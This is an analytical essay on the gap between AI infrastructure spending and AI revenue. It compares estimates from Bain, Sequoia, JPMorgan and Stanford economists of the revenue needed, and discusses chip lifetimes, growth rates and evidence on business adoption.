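Annualized revenue of $144 billion to $199 billion is more than customers will pay in 2026, because sales were much lower early in the year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $56 billion in the first nine months. OpenAI will add about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter if it keeps its November pace. Anthropic will add $17 billion if its sales don't grow, or $25 billion if they grow by 47% again. Their 2026 total would then be $85 billion to $93 billion, roughly four fifths of the $108 billion annualized figure.

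Reducing the table's other rows by a fifth as well gives the range of $115 billion to $165 billion for the whole industry. The first comparison below uses spending from the same year, and the second uses Bain's forecast for 2031.

| AI revenue | AI infrastructure spending | Spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $115–165 billion (2026) | $700–950 billion (2026) | $4–8 |
| $115–165 billion (2026) | $1.5 trillion (2031) | $9–13 |

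Using the 2031 figure makes the gap look much wider because it includes five more years of growth in spending but none in revenue. Even a one-year mismatch matters. The two labs' sales rose from about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $27 billion a year later, so comparing 2025 revenue with 2026 spending would make the ratio of spending to revenue more than five times its true value.

It is also reasonable to compare 2026 revenue with 2025 spending. Some of the data centers that companies are paying for in 2026 won't open until 2027 or later, so much of this year's revenue comes from equipment they bought earlier. The five hyperscalers' capex in 2025 was $447 billion, about three to four times the revenue estimate for 2026. That total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out smaller builders.

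None of these ratios measures a loss. Depreciation spreads the cost of a data center over many years, so a company can spend several dollars on construction for each dollar of current revenue and still make money if sales keep rising. But revenue also has to pay for electricity, staff and research, so a ratio of one would not mean that the industry was breaking even.

### Returns that don't count as AI revenue

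Meta is the clearest example of what the revenue estimate leaves out. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capex in 2026, but it uses most of its AI to choose posts and advertisements for its own apps. If a better model leads more people to click on an advertisement, Meta records the extra money as advertising revenue. Leaving Meta out of the comparison would lower the midpoint of the 2026 range from about $6 of spending per dollar of revenue to about $5.

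Meta's revenue rose by 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter, an increase of about $13 billion from a year earlier. If AI caused a quarter of that increase, it would be adding $13 billion in revenue at an annual rate, about a tenth of Meta's capex. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the gain would be about $53 billion a year, well under half of capex. AI's true share is hard to determine because Meta also gains users, shows more advertisements and raises prices, and it used older forms of AI to choose advertisements long before the current boom.

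Some advertising gains also come at the expense of other AI spenders. If an advertiser moves $1 million from Google to Meta because Meta's AI finds more buyers, the two companies together have no more money for data centers. OpenAI's reported revenue already includes its advertising, so that needs no separate adjustment.

Companies that build data centers also use AI to reduce their own costs. If a company employs 50,000 engineers at $300,000 each and AI lets it do the same work with 10% fewer, it saves $1.5 billion a year. No customer pays for this, so it doesn't appear in any count of AI revenue. The saving is worth more to the company than $1.5 billion of new sales, since providing a service to customers costs money. But the company has to subtract the cost of running the AI, including the income it could have earned by renting the same chips to someone else.

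Savings at businesses that buy AI don't count as AI revenue. If a bank pays $10 million a year for AI and saves $30 million, only the $10 million reaches the AI industry. The bank keeps the other $20 million, which may persuade it to buy more AI later but doesn't help pay for the AI industry's data centers.

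## Working out how much revenue the spending needs

If companies keep spending $1.5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, customers will probably have to pay $4 trillion to $6 trillion a year for AI before the spending is profitable. Bain's figure of $6 trillion, the top of that range, comes from dividing one number by another. Adding up the costs of owning and running the data centers gives about $4.5 trillion. Both figures are estimates of required revenue, the amount that would pay for the spending under stated assumptions, rather than forecasts of what customers will pay.

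### Bain's division

Bain divides yearly spending by a capex ratio, which is capex as a share of revenue:

*required revenue = yearly spending ÷ capex ratio = $1.5 trillion ÷ 0.25 = $6 trillion*

Dina reports that Bain chose 25% because it is in line with trends among cloud providers. Bain (2025) used the same ratio in the previous edition and called such ratios "sustainable", but didn't name the companies or years the ratios came from.

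A different ratio changes the answer a great deal:

| Capex ratio | Required revenue for $1.5 trillion of spending |
|---|---|
| 15% | $10 trillion |
| 25% | $6 trillion |
| 35% | $4.3 trillion |
| 50% | $3 trillion |

The hyperscalers' capex-to-revenue ratios have moved across most of this range in a few years. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five companies' combined capex at about $97 billion in 2020, or roughly 11% of their revenue. In 2025 the ratio was about 26%. In the third quarter of 2026, it was about 50% at Microsoft and 54% at Meta. Oracle's was 148% in its latest quarter.

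Bain's 25% is therefore close to the 2025 average but far below the current level. Even so, $3 trillion might not be enough. The investor Tunguz estimates on his blog that AI data centers will use up 90% of the five companies' operating cash flow in 2026, compared with 40% in the past. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their total capex to exceed operating cash flow for the first time. Companies can spend more than their operating cash flow during a construction boom, but not indefinitely without new money from lenders or shareholders.

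The companies' ratios also divide spending that is mostly for AI by revenue that comes mostly from other products. AI spending in 2026 is roughly 400% to 800% of AI revenue.

A better way to judge the 25% is by how much revenue it leaves for other costs. If a company spends the same amount every year, its depreciation eventually equals its capex. At a ratio of 25%, depreciation then takes a quarter of revenue, leaving three quarters for electricity, staff, research, marketing and profit, compared with only half at a ratio of 50%.

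Oracle may end up near Bain's ratio. Its depreciation could rise from $4 billion in 2025 to $56 billion by 2029, or 28% of the revenue analysts expect, according to the technology blog DSHR (2026). That 28% assumes revenue of about $200 billion, more than two and a half times Oracle's current annualized level. If revenue grows more slowly, depreciation will take a larger share.

It is also unclear whose revenue the ratio should apply to. A cloud provider's revenue includes rent from software firms, which charge their own customers more than they pay the cloud provider. If 25% is the right ratio for cloud companies' revenue, they would need $6 trillion, and final customers would have to pay even more. Bain compares the $6 trillion with what consumers and businesses might spend on AI, so it evidently applies the ratio to the whole industry.

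Dina reports that funding the build-out would require adding about 1% a year to global economic growth. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so an extra 1% a year for five years comes to about $6 trillion. Bain's two statements are consistent if all the revenue has to come from new output and none of it replaces other purchases.

### Building the requirement from costs

A calculation from costs takes longer, but it shows which assumptions matter. The owner of a data center has to recover its cost, pay to run it and earn a return for investors:

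*required cloud revenue = depreciation + running costs + (rate of return × capital tied up)*

The example below assumes that spending stays at $1.5 trillion a year, assets last six years on average, investors need a 10% return, running costs are $0.3 trillion a year, and companies selling products built on cloud services keep half of what their customers pay.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
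| Depreciation | Equals yearly spending once spending is steady | $1.5 trillion |
| Return | 10% of $4.5 trillion of capital | $0.45 trillion |
| Running costs | Assumption | $0.3 trillion |
| **Required cloud revenue** | 1.5 + 0.45 + 0.3 | **$2.25 trillion** |
| **Required from final customers** | $2.25 trillion ÷ 0.5 | **$4.5 trillion** |

The capital tied up is the part of the purchase price that owners haven't yet recovered. Six years of purchases cost $9 trillion. Some of the equipment is new and some is almost worn out, so on average owners have recovered half its cost, which leaves $4.5 trillion. The match with the last line of the table is a coincidence.

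The six-year average combines short-lived chips with long-lived buildings. If computing equipment is two thirds of the cost, and the buildings and power equipment last 20 years, a six-year average means the computing equipment lasts about four and a half years.

Running costs of $0.3 trillion are also plausible. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, $9 trillion buys about 220 GW of capacity. If the sites draw two thirds of that on average, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $100 billion a year. The other $200 billion would cover staff, repairs, insurance and property taxes.

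The least certain assumption is how much of each customer's dollar reaches the cloud company. In the earlier example of a $100 coding tool, the cloud company received $40. If that 40% share were typical, customers would have to pay $5.6 trillion. Bain's $6 trillion corresponds to a share of 37.5%, so a fairly small change in this assumption explains the whole difference between the two methods.

Current figures are a poor guide to this share, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in the third quarter were as large as its revenue. In the long run, model companies have to keep enough of their revenue to pay researchers, support customers and earn a profit. A cloud company that sells its own chatbot has those costs too, even though it doesn't have to share the revenue.

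The rate of return matters less. Each percentage point adds $45 billion to required cloud revenue and $90 billion to what customers have to pay. Tunguz reports that loans secured on AI chips carry interest of about 14%, triple the rate on safer corporate debt. Customers would have to pay $4.9 trillion if all the capital cost that much, and about $4 trillion if it cost a third as much. The example also leaves out taxes on profit, which would raise the required revenue slightly.

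Steady spending is the assumption least likely to hold in 2031. If spending grows by 14% a year from $780 billion and reaches Bain's forecast that year, much of the equipment in use will have been bought in earlier years, when spending was lower. Depreciation will then be about $1.1 trillion, rather than the $1.5 trillion that steady spending would imply. The required revenue in 2031 would be about $1.75 trillion for the cloud and $3.5 trillion from final customers. The full $4.5 trillion would be needed only after several more years of spending at the same level.

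### How long chips stay useful

Shorter chip lives make AI more expensive to provide, but a calculation that holds spending at $1.5 trillion a year can obscure this, because depreciation is $1.5 trillion whether chips last three years or six. The same spending keeps about 150 GW of computing running with three-year chips and about 290 GW with six-year chips.

The effect is clearer if capacity stays the same. The next table shows the cost of keeping 220 GW in operation, with $6 trillion of computing equipment and $3 trillion of buildings and power equipment. The other assumptions are unchanged. Amounts are in trillions of dollars a year.

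| Life of computing equipment | Spending on replacement | Required cloud revenue | Required from final customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.15 | 2.90 | 5.8 |
| 4 years | 1.65 | 2.40 | 4.8 |
| 5 years | 1.35 | 2.10 | 4.2 |
| 6 years | 1.15 | 1.90 | 3.8 |

Cutting the life from six years to three raises the revenue each gigawatt would have to earn for its owner by about half, from $9 billion a year to about $13 billion.

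Estimates of how long AI chips stay useful vary more widely than this table does. Kshirsagar and Chen argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2026) that the chips last only one to three years before they fail or become obsolete, while companies spread their cost over five or six. They call the difference a "capital subsidy", which lets the largest companies pursue customers aggressively while the market is still forming. The consultancy McKinsey uses a figure in between, assuming in its spending model that AI chips are replaced every four years, according to the bank MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025).

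Amazon's cloud division spreads the cost of its servers over five years, the shortest period of any large cloud provider, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. All the large providers therefore expect their servers to last longer than Kshirsagar and Chen think AI chips do.

*Selling ice, pricing time*, an article in the newsletter marketstack, calls the investor Michael Burry the best-known critic of the longer schedules. The case for a short life is mainly economic. A company pays for a chip at the start, but the price it can charge for the chip's work falls as faster chips arrive. It has to recover the full cost before the chip stops being competitive, while also paying for its replacement. High demand doesn't solve this if each chip earns too little.

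People who argue that chips have a longer useful life reply that old chips can move to easier work. A company might train its most advanced models on new chips, then use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and later run cheaper models on them. On this view, a chip can still make money for years after better ones are available.

Rental prices are the best test of these arguments because they show what customers will pay for an old chip. Take the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when it went on sale in 2022. Suppose a cloud company paid $40,000 for one, including its share of the server, and rents it out 70% of the time. If the chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $1,050 a year. To recover the purchase price and the electricity, the company needs an average rent of about $1.50 an hour over five years, or $2.35 an hour over three.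 It would have to charge more to cover buildings, staff and a return for investors.

Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (July 2026) lists H100 rents falling below roughly $2 an hour as a warning sign that would weaken the case for long useful lives. This suggests that rents were still around or above that level in July, when the oldest H100s were more than three and a half years old. Customers don't usually pay that much for equipment that is no longer useful, so this is evidence against a useful life of one to three years.

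It is weaker evidence for a life of six years, because computing has been so scarce that Microsoft can't meet demand. If supply catches up, rents for old chips will probably fall first, since they do less work for the same electricity. Companies also bought most of their AI chips in 2025 and 2026, so nobody has yet seen what happens to prices when so many chips age at once.

An owner can keep running a chip even when the rent no longer covers its original cost. Electricity for the H100 in the example costs about 12 cents an hour. At a rent of $1 an hour, the investment would be disappointing, but the owner would still earn more by renting the chip out than by switching it off. The exception is a site short of power, where a new chip could do more valuable work with the same electricity.

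For now, four to six years seems more likely than three. With the example's other assumptions unchanged, that range would require $3.8 trillion to $4.8 trillion in revenue from customers.

The accounting dispute can also move share prices. Five large companies spread the cost of their servers over more than three years. DSHR (2025) calculates that if they used three years, their reported profits would fall and, at the same ratio of market value to profit, they would lose $780 billion in market value. With two years, they would lose $1.6 trillion. Investors would then be less willing to fund new servers, even though the cash already paid for the existing ones would be unchanged.

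### Sequoia's question

The best-known early calculation came from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In September 2023 he asked who would pay for all the chips that Nvidia was selling. His formula has two steps:

*required revenue = Nvidia's yearly chip sales × 2 × 2*

The first doubling covers the other costs of a data center, such as buildings and energy. The second assumes that companies selling AI products keep half of their revenue after paying for computing. From one year's chip sales of $50 billion, Cahn calculated that those chips would have to bring in $200 billion of revenue over their lifetimes. In June 2024 he repeated the calculation with expected sales of $150 billion and got $600 billion.

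Cahn's $600 billion was the required revenue. He assumed that AI companies would earn about $100 billion, so his revenue gap was $500 billion. People often describe the $600 billion itself as the gap. For example, *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) uses "Sequoia 600 billion revenue gap" as a keyword.

AI companies have since come close to the first target, with annualized revenue of $144 billion to $199 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But spending has grown faster. AI infrastructure spending in 2026 is $700 billion to $950 billion, and doubling it, as in Cahn's second step, gives required revenue of $1.4 trillion to $1.9 trillion, even without counting energy costs.

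Cahn's formula is very similar to the cost-based calculation above. It includes the equipment, the running costs and the half that sellers keep, but no return on capital. It therefore tests only whether the industry can get its money back. Investors who waited several years just to break even would be disappointed.

### JPMorgan's 10% return

In 2025, JPMorgan calculated that AI would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, forever, to earn a 10% return on the money invested through 2030. The AI news site Aigazine reports that the bank expected data centers to cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion over five years. The answer fits a simple formula:

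*required revenue = total investment × rate of return = $6.5 trillion × 10% = $650 billion*

JPMorgan equated the result to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, which implies about 1.56 billion users. This makes the amount easier to picture, but businesses will probably pay much of it.

This formula works for an investment that lasts forever, such as land. A $1 million field that earns $100,000 a year after expenses returns 10%, and the owner still has the field. Chips wear out or become obsolete, so their owner also has to recover the purchase price. If the assets last six years on average, depreciation on $6.5 trillion of them is nearly $1.1 trillion a year, more than JPMorgan's whole requirement.

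The $650 billion makes more sense as the profit needed after paying to replace old equipment and run the data centers. The revenue needed is much higher, but AI companies' annualized revenue is only between a fifth and a third of $650 billion.

According to Aigazine, JPMorgan expected only $1.5 trillion of the investment to come from highly rated corporate bonds. This suggests that JPMorgan's $7 trillion figure is the total cost of construction rather than the amount borrowed.

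### Revenue over the life of the equipment

Two Stanford economists use a method that deals with both the cost of the equipment and the wait for a return. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, take spending as given and solve for the revenue that would justify it. They count future revenue at less than its face value, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere while they waited. This is a discounted cash flow model:

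*spending = cash received in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + cash received in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + ...*

Here *r* is the yearly return that investors require. If a company spends $100 on equipment that lasts six years and needs a 10% return, it must receive about $23 a year, or $138 in total. If the cash arrives late, the total must be higher. Revenue must exceed that total, because the company also has to cover costs such as electricity and staff.

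Bernstein and Cummings estimate that six companies (the five hyperscalers and SpaceX) have spent $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and received $277 billion in revenue. The companies need $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. Bernstein and Cummings expect them to spend another $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which raises the revenue needed to between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion over ten years.

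The companies need $520 billion to $850 billion in revenue next year alone, roughly three to four and a half times their estimated revenue for this year. The requirement is so high partly because revenue started slowly. Chips bought in 2024 may have only a few useful years left, and each year of low sales leaves more to earn in the remaining ones.

Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, points out that the economists assume the cost of capital won't rise much, even though interest rates are already rising. A larger rise would make their estimate too low. She also reports that Goldman Sachs found that the hyperscalers' AI revenue is below what they need to break even on capex, though the bank is more optimistic that they will get there.

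Other researchers have reached similar answers. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) describes a comparison by Callum Williams of The Economist, in which several estimates of the additional yearly revenue needed by 2030 fall between $2.4 trillion and $3 trillion. Their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right, because estimates based on the same companies' spending plans and similar chip lives tend to produce similar results.

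The two economists say this is five to six times what the companies earn now, which implies current revenue of about $500 billion a year. That is far above the $144 billion to $199 billion that customers pay for AI products. The $500 billion probably includes indirect gains, such as higher advertising sales, or payments between AI companies. If only customers' payments are counted, the increase needed is much larger.

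### Where the 250 million jobs come from

The headline of Collins's TechRadar article calls replacing 250 million jobs "the only way to solve" AI's $2.5 trillion problem. Both numbers probably come from Ivezic's analysis on his website, PostQuantum.com. He estimates that AI companies need $2.5 trillion a year to justify today's spending, which he converts into either 25 million or 250 million jobs, depending on how much of AI's value the companies keep.

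Blake (2026), in *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs*, gives the other main assumption, which is that each job pays $100,000. The calculation is then:

*jobs = required revenue ÷ (pay per job × share of the saving that AI companies keep)*

| Share that AI companies keep | Jobs needed for $2.5 trillion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25 million |
| 50% | 50 million |
| One third | 75 million |
| 10% | 250 million |

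Blake equates $2.5 trillion with 250 million jobs at $100,000 each, leaving out the share of their savings that businesses would pay AI companies. Those jobs would pay $25 trillion, ten times as much. The two figures match only if that share is 10%.

That is possible where AI companies compete hard on price. But it gives the high end of Ivezic's range, and the low end is a tenth as large. In the earlier example of a bank that pays $10 million for AI and saves $30 million, the AI companies keep a third of the savings. At that share, the requirement would be 75 million jobs, a little under half of the 159 million on US payrolls. AI companies also sell outside the US, so the US workforce isn't a limit.

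Another reason "the only way" is wrong is that businesses also buy AI to make new products or do more work with the same staff, and consumers pay for it without replacing anyone. The jobs figure is most useful for picturing how large $2.5 trillion is, much like JPMorgan's iPhone bill.

The investment firm PIMCO calculates that if $1.2 trillion a year moved from US workers' pay to the owners of capital, labor's share of national income would fall by four percentage points. That share fell by five points between 2000 and 2010, when US manufacturers lost business to Chinese competitors. PIMCO is more careful than TechRadar's headline because it states its assumption that labor savings are the only benefit of AI. Under the same assumption, $2.5 trillion taken entirely from US workers' pay would lower labor's share by about eight points.

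Ivezic's $2.5 trillion figure itself is reasonable. It works out to about $2.60 to $3.60 for each dollar that companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, a range that includes the $3 from final customers required in the cost-based example. His figure is less than half of Bain's mainly because his is for today's spending and Bain's is for 2031.

### The same spending under each method

Published estimates of the required revenue range from $600 billion to $6 trillion a year. Applying each estimate's method to the same spending of $1.5 trillion a year shows how much of that range comes from differences in method.

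| Method | Published result | Result for $1.5 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, as reported by Aigazine | $650 billion a year | $0.75 trillion a year |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years | $3.4–4.9 trillion a year |
| Sequoia, 2024 | $600 billion | $3.6 trillion a year |
| Cost-based example | — | $4.5 trillion a year |
| Bain, as reported by Dina | $6 trillion a year | $6 trillion a year |

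JPMorgan's line uses five years of spending, or $7.5 trillion. Sequoia's adds the $0.3 trillion of running costs before doubling the total. The line for Bernstein and Cummings uses the ratio of their ten-year revenue requirement to their $5.7 trillion of spending, a ratio of 2.3 to 3.3. That line covers the revenue of the companies that own the data centers, so final customers might have to pay more if other sellers take a share.

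Bain's $6 trillion is ten times Sequoia's $600 billion, mostly because Bain started from higher spending. Cahn's formula started from $300 billion of data center costs, while Bain's forecast plus running costs comes to $1.8 trillion, six times as much. Differences in method account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Bain's figure is also about nine times JPMorgan's, although the two firms assume similar investment. Almost all of that difference comes from JPMorgan treating chips as if they lasted forever.

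Recent spending forecasts differ much less than the methods for calculating the required revenue do. Goldman Sachs expects about $7.6 trillion of AI capex from 2026 to 2031, an average of nearly $1.3 trillion a year. Using that average in the cost-based example would lower the required revenue from $4.5 trillion to $3.8 trillion. Keeping the original spending figure but changing the cloud's share of customer payments from 50% to 40% would raise the required revenue to $5.6 trillion.

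## Judging whether the missing revenue can arrive

Customers could plausibly pay $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year for AI by 2031, which is what Bain expects from existing kinds of product. The $6 trillion that Bain says the industry needs is much less likely, because sales would have to more than double every year for five years and about half the money would have to come from products that nobody sells yet. If the revenue doesn't come, companies will probably cut their spending well before 2031, so the gap may never exceed $4 trillion a year.

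### Bain's list of revenue sources

Bain expects some of the $6 trillion to come from existing kinds of product and the rest from four newer sources. The amounts below come from Dina, except the new products figure, which comes from 金融界.

| Source | Yearly amount by 2031 | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | $200–400 billion | Revenue |
| Business uses, such as software development and customer service | $1–1.4 trillion | Revenue for AI providers |
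| Chatbots that carry ads and replace much of web search | $100–200 billion or more | Revenue |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and other automation | $400 billion | Size of a market |
| Simulations and robots | $900 billion | An opportunity, if research and manufacturing costs fall by 10% |
| New products | About $3 trillion | What is still missing |

The first two rows add up to $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion, as Open Magazine points out. Most press accounts give only the $4.2 trillion figure, which assumes that both rows reach the top of their ranges. Josh Marshall, who founded the news site Talking Points Memo, puts the gap at about $4.5 trillion, the middle of the range, in the site's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue’s Gonna Come From*. He also compares the $6 trillion with Gartner's forecast for worldwide IT spending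 in 2026, which is only slightly higher.

Search, automation, simulations and robots would add $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Subtracting that from the gap leaves $2.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion, so the $3 trillion for new products is the amount left over, not an estimate of what people would buy.

Bain's examples of new products include treatments for rare diseases, mental health support at any hour, better materials for batteries and chips, and automated research in fields such as fusion energy. 金融界 gives an amount only for mental health, where it puts unmet demand at "billions of dollars". Even $30 billion would be 1% of the remainder. Medicines are a much larger market, at roughly $2 trillion a year worldwide, but clinical trials usually take six years or more. Most drugs discovered with AI in 2027 won't be on sale in 2031, although drug companies will pay for the AI much sooner.

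The remainder also depends heavily on the $6 trillion figure. The cost-based calculation in the previous section gave required revenue of $3.5 trillion in 2031 if spending grows steadily until then. The revenue sources that Bain estimates add up to $2.6 trillion to $3.3 trillion, which would nearly cover that without any new products, although some of those estimates are generous.

### Market opportunities and revenue

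AI companies can't pay for data centers with money their customers save. This matters most for the $900 billion from simulations and robots. Bain assumes that costs will fall by 10% in industries such as cars, electronics, chips, aerospace and defense. If the $900 billion is the whole saving, these industries must now spend $9 trillion a year on research and manufacturing. That total is believable, so the $900 billion is probably the whole saving.

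AI sellers could collect all of it only if manufacturers handed over every dollar they saved, which would leave manufacturers little reason to buy. If the sellers collected a third, as in the earlier bank example, they would receive $300 billion. The revenue sources for which Bain gives estimates would then total $2 trillion to $2.7 trillion.

The $400 billion for automation has a similar problem. According to 金融界, it includes the value of keeping machines running longer and spending less on training and operations. It also includes robotaxis, but a passenger who pays $20 for a driverless taxi ride is mostly paying for the car, electricity, cleaning and insurance. The car also does much of its computing on its own chips, which aren't part of the $1.5 trillion for data centers.

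Advertising in chatbots would be real revenue, but much of it would be taken from other companies that are building data centers. Bain's figure of $100 billion to $200 billion is about half to all of what Google's search business took in during 2024, which was about $198 billion. OpenAI's yearly advertising revenue of $3 billion would also have to double every year to reach $100 billion in 2031.

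The business row is more reliable because Bain describes it as money for providers. Still, if providers keep a third of the value they create, customers must gain $3 trillion to $4.2 trillion a year before they will pay providers $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

Bain & Company's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) estimates the profits that companies in every industry could win or lose between now and 2035. This figure is easy to confuse with the revenue gap, which comes from the same consultancy. If a retailer uses AI to take $1 billion of profit from a rival, the whole $1 billion is at stake, but the AI seller receives only what the retailer paid for the software.

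### The $800 billion gap in the 2025 edition

A year earlier, Bain had found a much smaller gap. Amounts are in trillions of dollars a year.

| | 2025 edition, for 2030 | 2026 edition, for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Required revenue | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Sources that Bain could identify | 1.2 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Gap | 0.8 | 4.2–4.8 |
| Identified share of the requirement | 60% | 20–30% |

Required revenue rose by $4 trillion, while revenue from identified sources rose by at most $0.6 trillion. The gap between them therefore grew by at least $3.4 trillion, or 85% of the increase in required revenue.

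Bain's 2026 edition estimated how much AI companies could sell, whereas its 2025 edition estimated how much customers could afford. The 2025 estimate assumed that companies would move all their on-premises IT budgets to the cloud and reinvest their AI savings from sales, marketing, customer support and research. Bain put the savings at about 20% of the budgets for those four functions.

The 2025 method was generous, because few companies will move everything to the cloud and much of what they move will have nothing to do with AI. But it may also have been too strict. The press release for that edition says the calculation covers companies in the US, while the $2 trillion requirement is worldwide. If so, Bain compared one country's budgets with the whole world's costs, and budgets elsewhere could have closed some or all of the gap. The report only says "companies", so it is unclear whether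 the calculation was limited to the US.

### The growth rates this requires

Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows the annual growth rate needed to reach each of four possible revenue levels five years later. The second column starts from the $108 billion, which is a floor, and the third starts from the fuller count of $144 billion to $199 billion.

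| Revenue in 2031 | Yearly growth from $108 billion | Yearly growth from $144–199 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion (Bain, existing products, low) | 62% | 43–53% |
| $1.8 trillion (Bain, existing products, high) | 76% | 55–66% |
| $3.5 trillion (cost-based requirement) | 101% | 77–89% |
| $6 trillion (Bain's requirement) | 123% | 98–111% |

The fuller count of revenue is a fairer starting point because the targets are for the whole industry, but the minimum figure is more certain. From either starting point, revenue has to roughly double every year to reach $6 trillion.

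Recent growth has been much faster than any of these rates. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) calls Anthropic's increase the cleanest reading yet of how fast businesses are spending their AI budgets. But that increase overstates growth in the market, because Anthropic started from only $1.4 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew more than fivefold over the year and 47% in the third quarter alone, compared with the roughly 22% a quarter needed to reach $6 trillion.

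That pace may already be over. OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow in October or November. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026), the financial writer Henry Blodget estimated Anthropic's monthly revenue from news reports and concluded that it barely grew between July and September.

A company's sales can grow by 47% from one quarter to the next even if they are flat within the second of those quarters, because they rose rapidly during the first. Suppose monthly sales are $2.6 billion in April, $3.8 billion in May and $5.2 billion in June, then stay between $5.6 billion and $5.7 billion from July to September. The second quarter of the year comes to $11.6 billion and the third to $17 billion, which are Anthropic's actual totals.

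Blodget's monthly figures are estimates, but they are supported by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in September at around $65 billion. The average for the quarter was $68 billion, so if Todd's figure is right, September was no better than July and August. Anthropic's price cuts may explain part of this. Two or three flat months don't prove much, especially after such fast growth. But if revenue stayed at $108 billion for a full year, it would then have to grow by 83% a year to reach $1.2 trillion in 2031, or by 173% a year to reach $6 trillion.

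Revenue over the next year should help distinguish between these outcomes. Starting from the floor, revenue in the third quarter of 2027 would be about $175 billion if it were on course for $1.2 trillion, and about $241 billion if it were on course for $6 trillion.

### How earlier revenue forecasts turned out

Forecasters have usually expected too little revenue from AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July.

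Even *AI 2027*, a scenario about extremely fast AI progress, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about 1.7 times that. If Bain's estimate for existing products is too low by the same factor, those products will bring in $2 trillion to $3.1 trillion in 2031. That would be a huge success for the industry, but only about a third to a half of $6 trillion.

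Bain has made the same kind of mistake. Its *Market for AI products and services could reach up to $990 billion* (2024) forecast $780 billion to $990 billion for AI hardware and software combined in 2027. Gartner now expects AI servers alone to bring in $957 billion that year. But this is mostly evidence that Bain underestimated spending on data centers, and higher spending makes the revenue problem harder.

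Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, though he notes that a lower result would still fall within his range. OpenAI's latest figure of $50 billion and Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion add up to $118 billion. Todd also found that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now. This record supports optimism about sales over a year or two more than it supports a forecast that depends on the world economy changing by 2031.

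### What businesses are getting from AI

Most US businesses are not yet AI customers. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

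These numbers leave a lot of room for growth, though new customers alone won't provide enough. If every US business used AI, the number of business users would quadruple. Revenue of $1.2 trillion is 11 times the $108 billion floor, so even if the number of other customers also quadrupled, the average customer would have to spend nearly three times as much as now. Reaching $6 trillion would take about 14 times as much per customer. Some customers already spend many times more than others, because a software team that runs AI agents all day can use hundreds of times more computing than an office worker who asks a chatbot a few questions.

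Evidence of profits is weaker. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Anthropic's sales were growing more than tenfold at the time, so companies were spending far more on AI, but no larger share of them reported an effect on profit. The gains may be going to a few heavy users, or companies may be paying for experiments that they will later cancel. Bain & Company's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) fits the first explanation somewhat better, because it describes companies moving operating budgets from staff to payments for AI use, which they are unlikely to do for long without some benefit.

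US productivity doesn't yet show a clear effect either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reports the increase in output per hour from a year earlier for the third quarter, which is at the low end of its range over the past two years. This is weak evidence against AI's usefulness, because current AI sales are too small to move the total much. If US customers pay $70 billion a year for AI and gain three times that, their $210 billion gain is less than 1% of an economy of more than $30 trillion. Gains large enough to justify trillions of dollars of AI sales would be much easier to see in the productivity data.

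AI companies placed many of the unfilled orders in the cloud companies' backlogs, so the backlogs are weaker evidence of demand than they look. EconoTimes reports $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments on top of Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments. The total is more than 15 times Anthropic's annualized revenue. A large order from Anthropic shows that the company expects to find customers, but those customers haven't yet agreed to pay.

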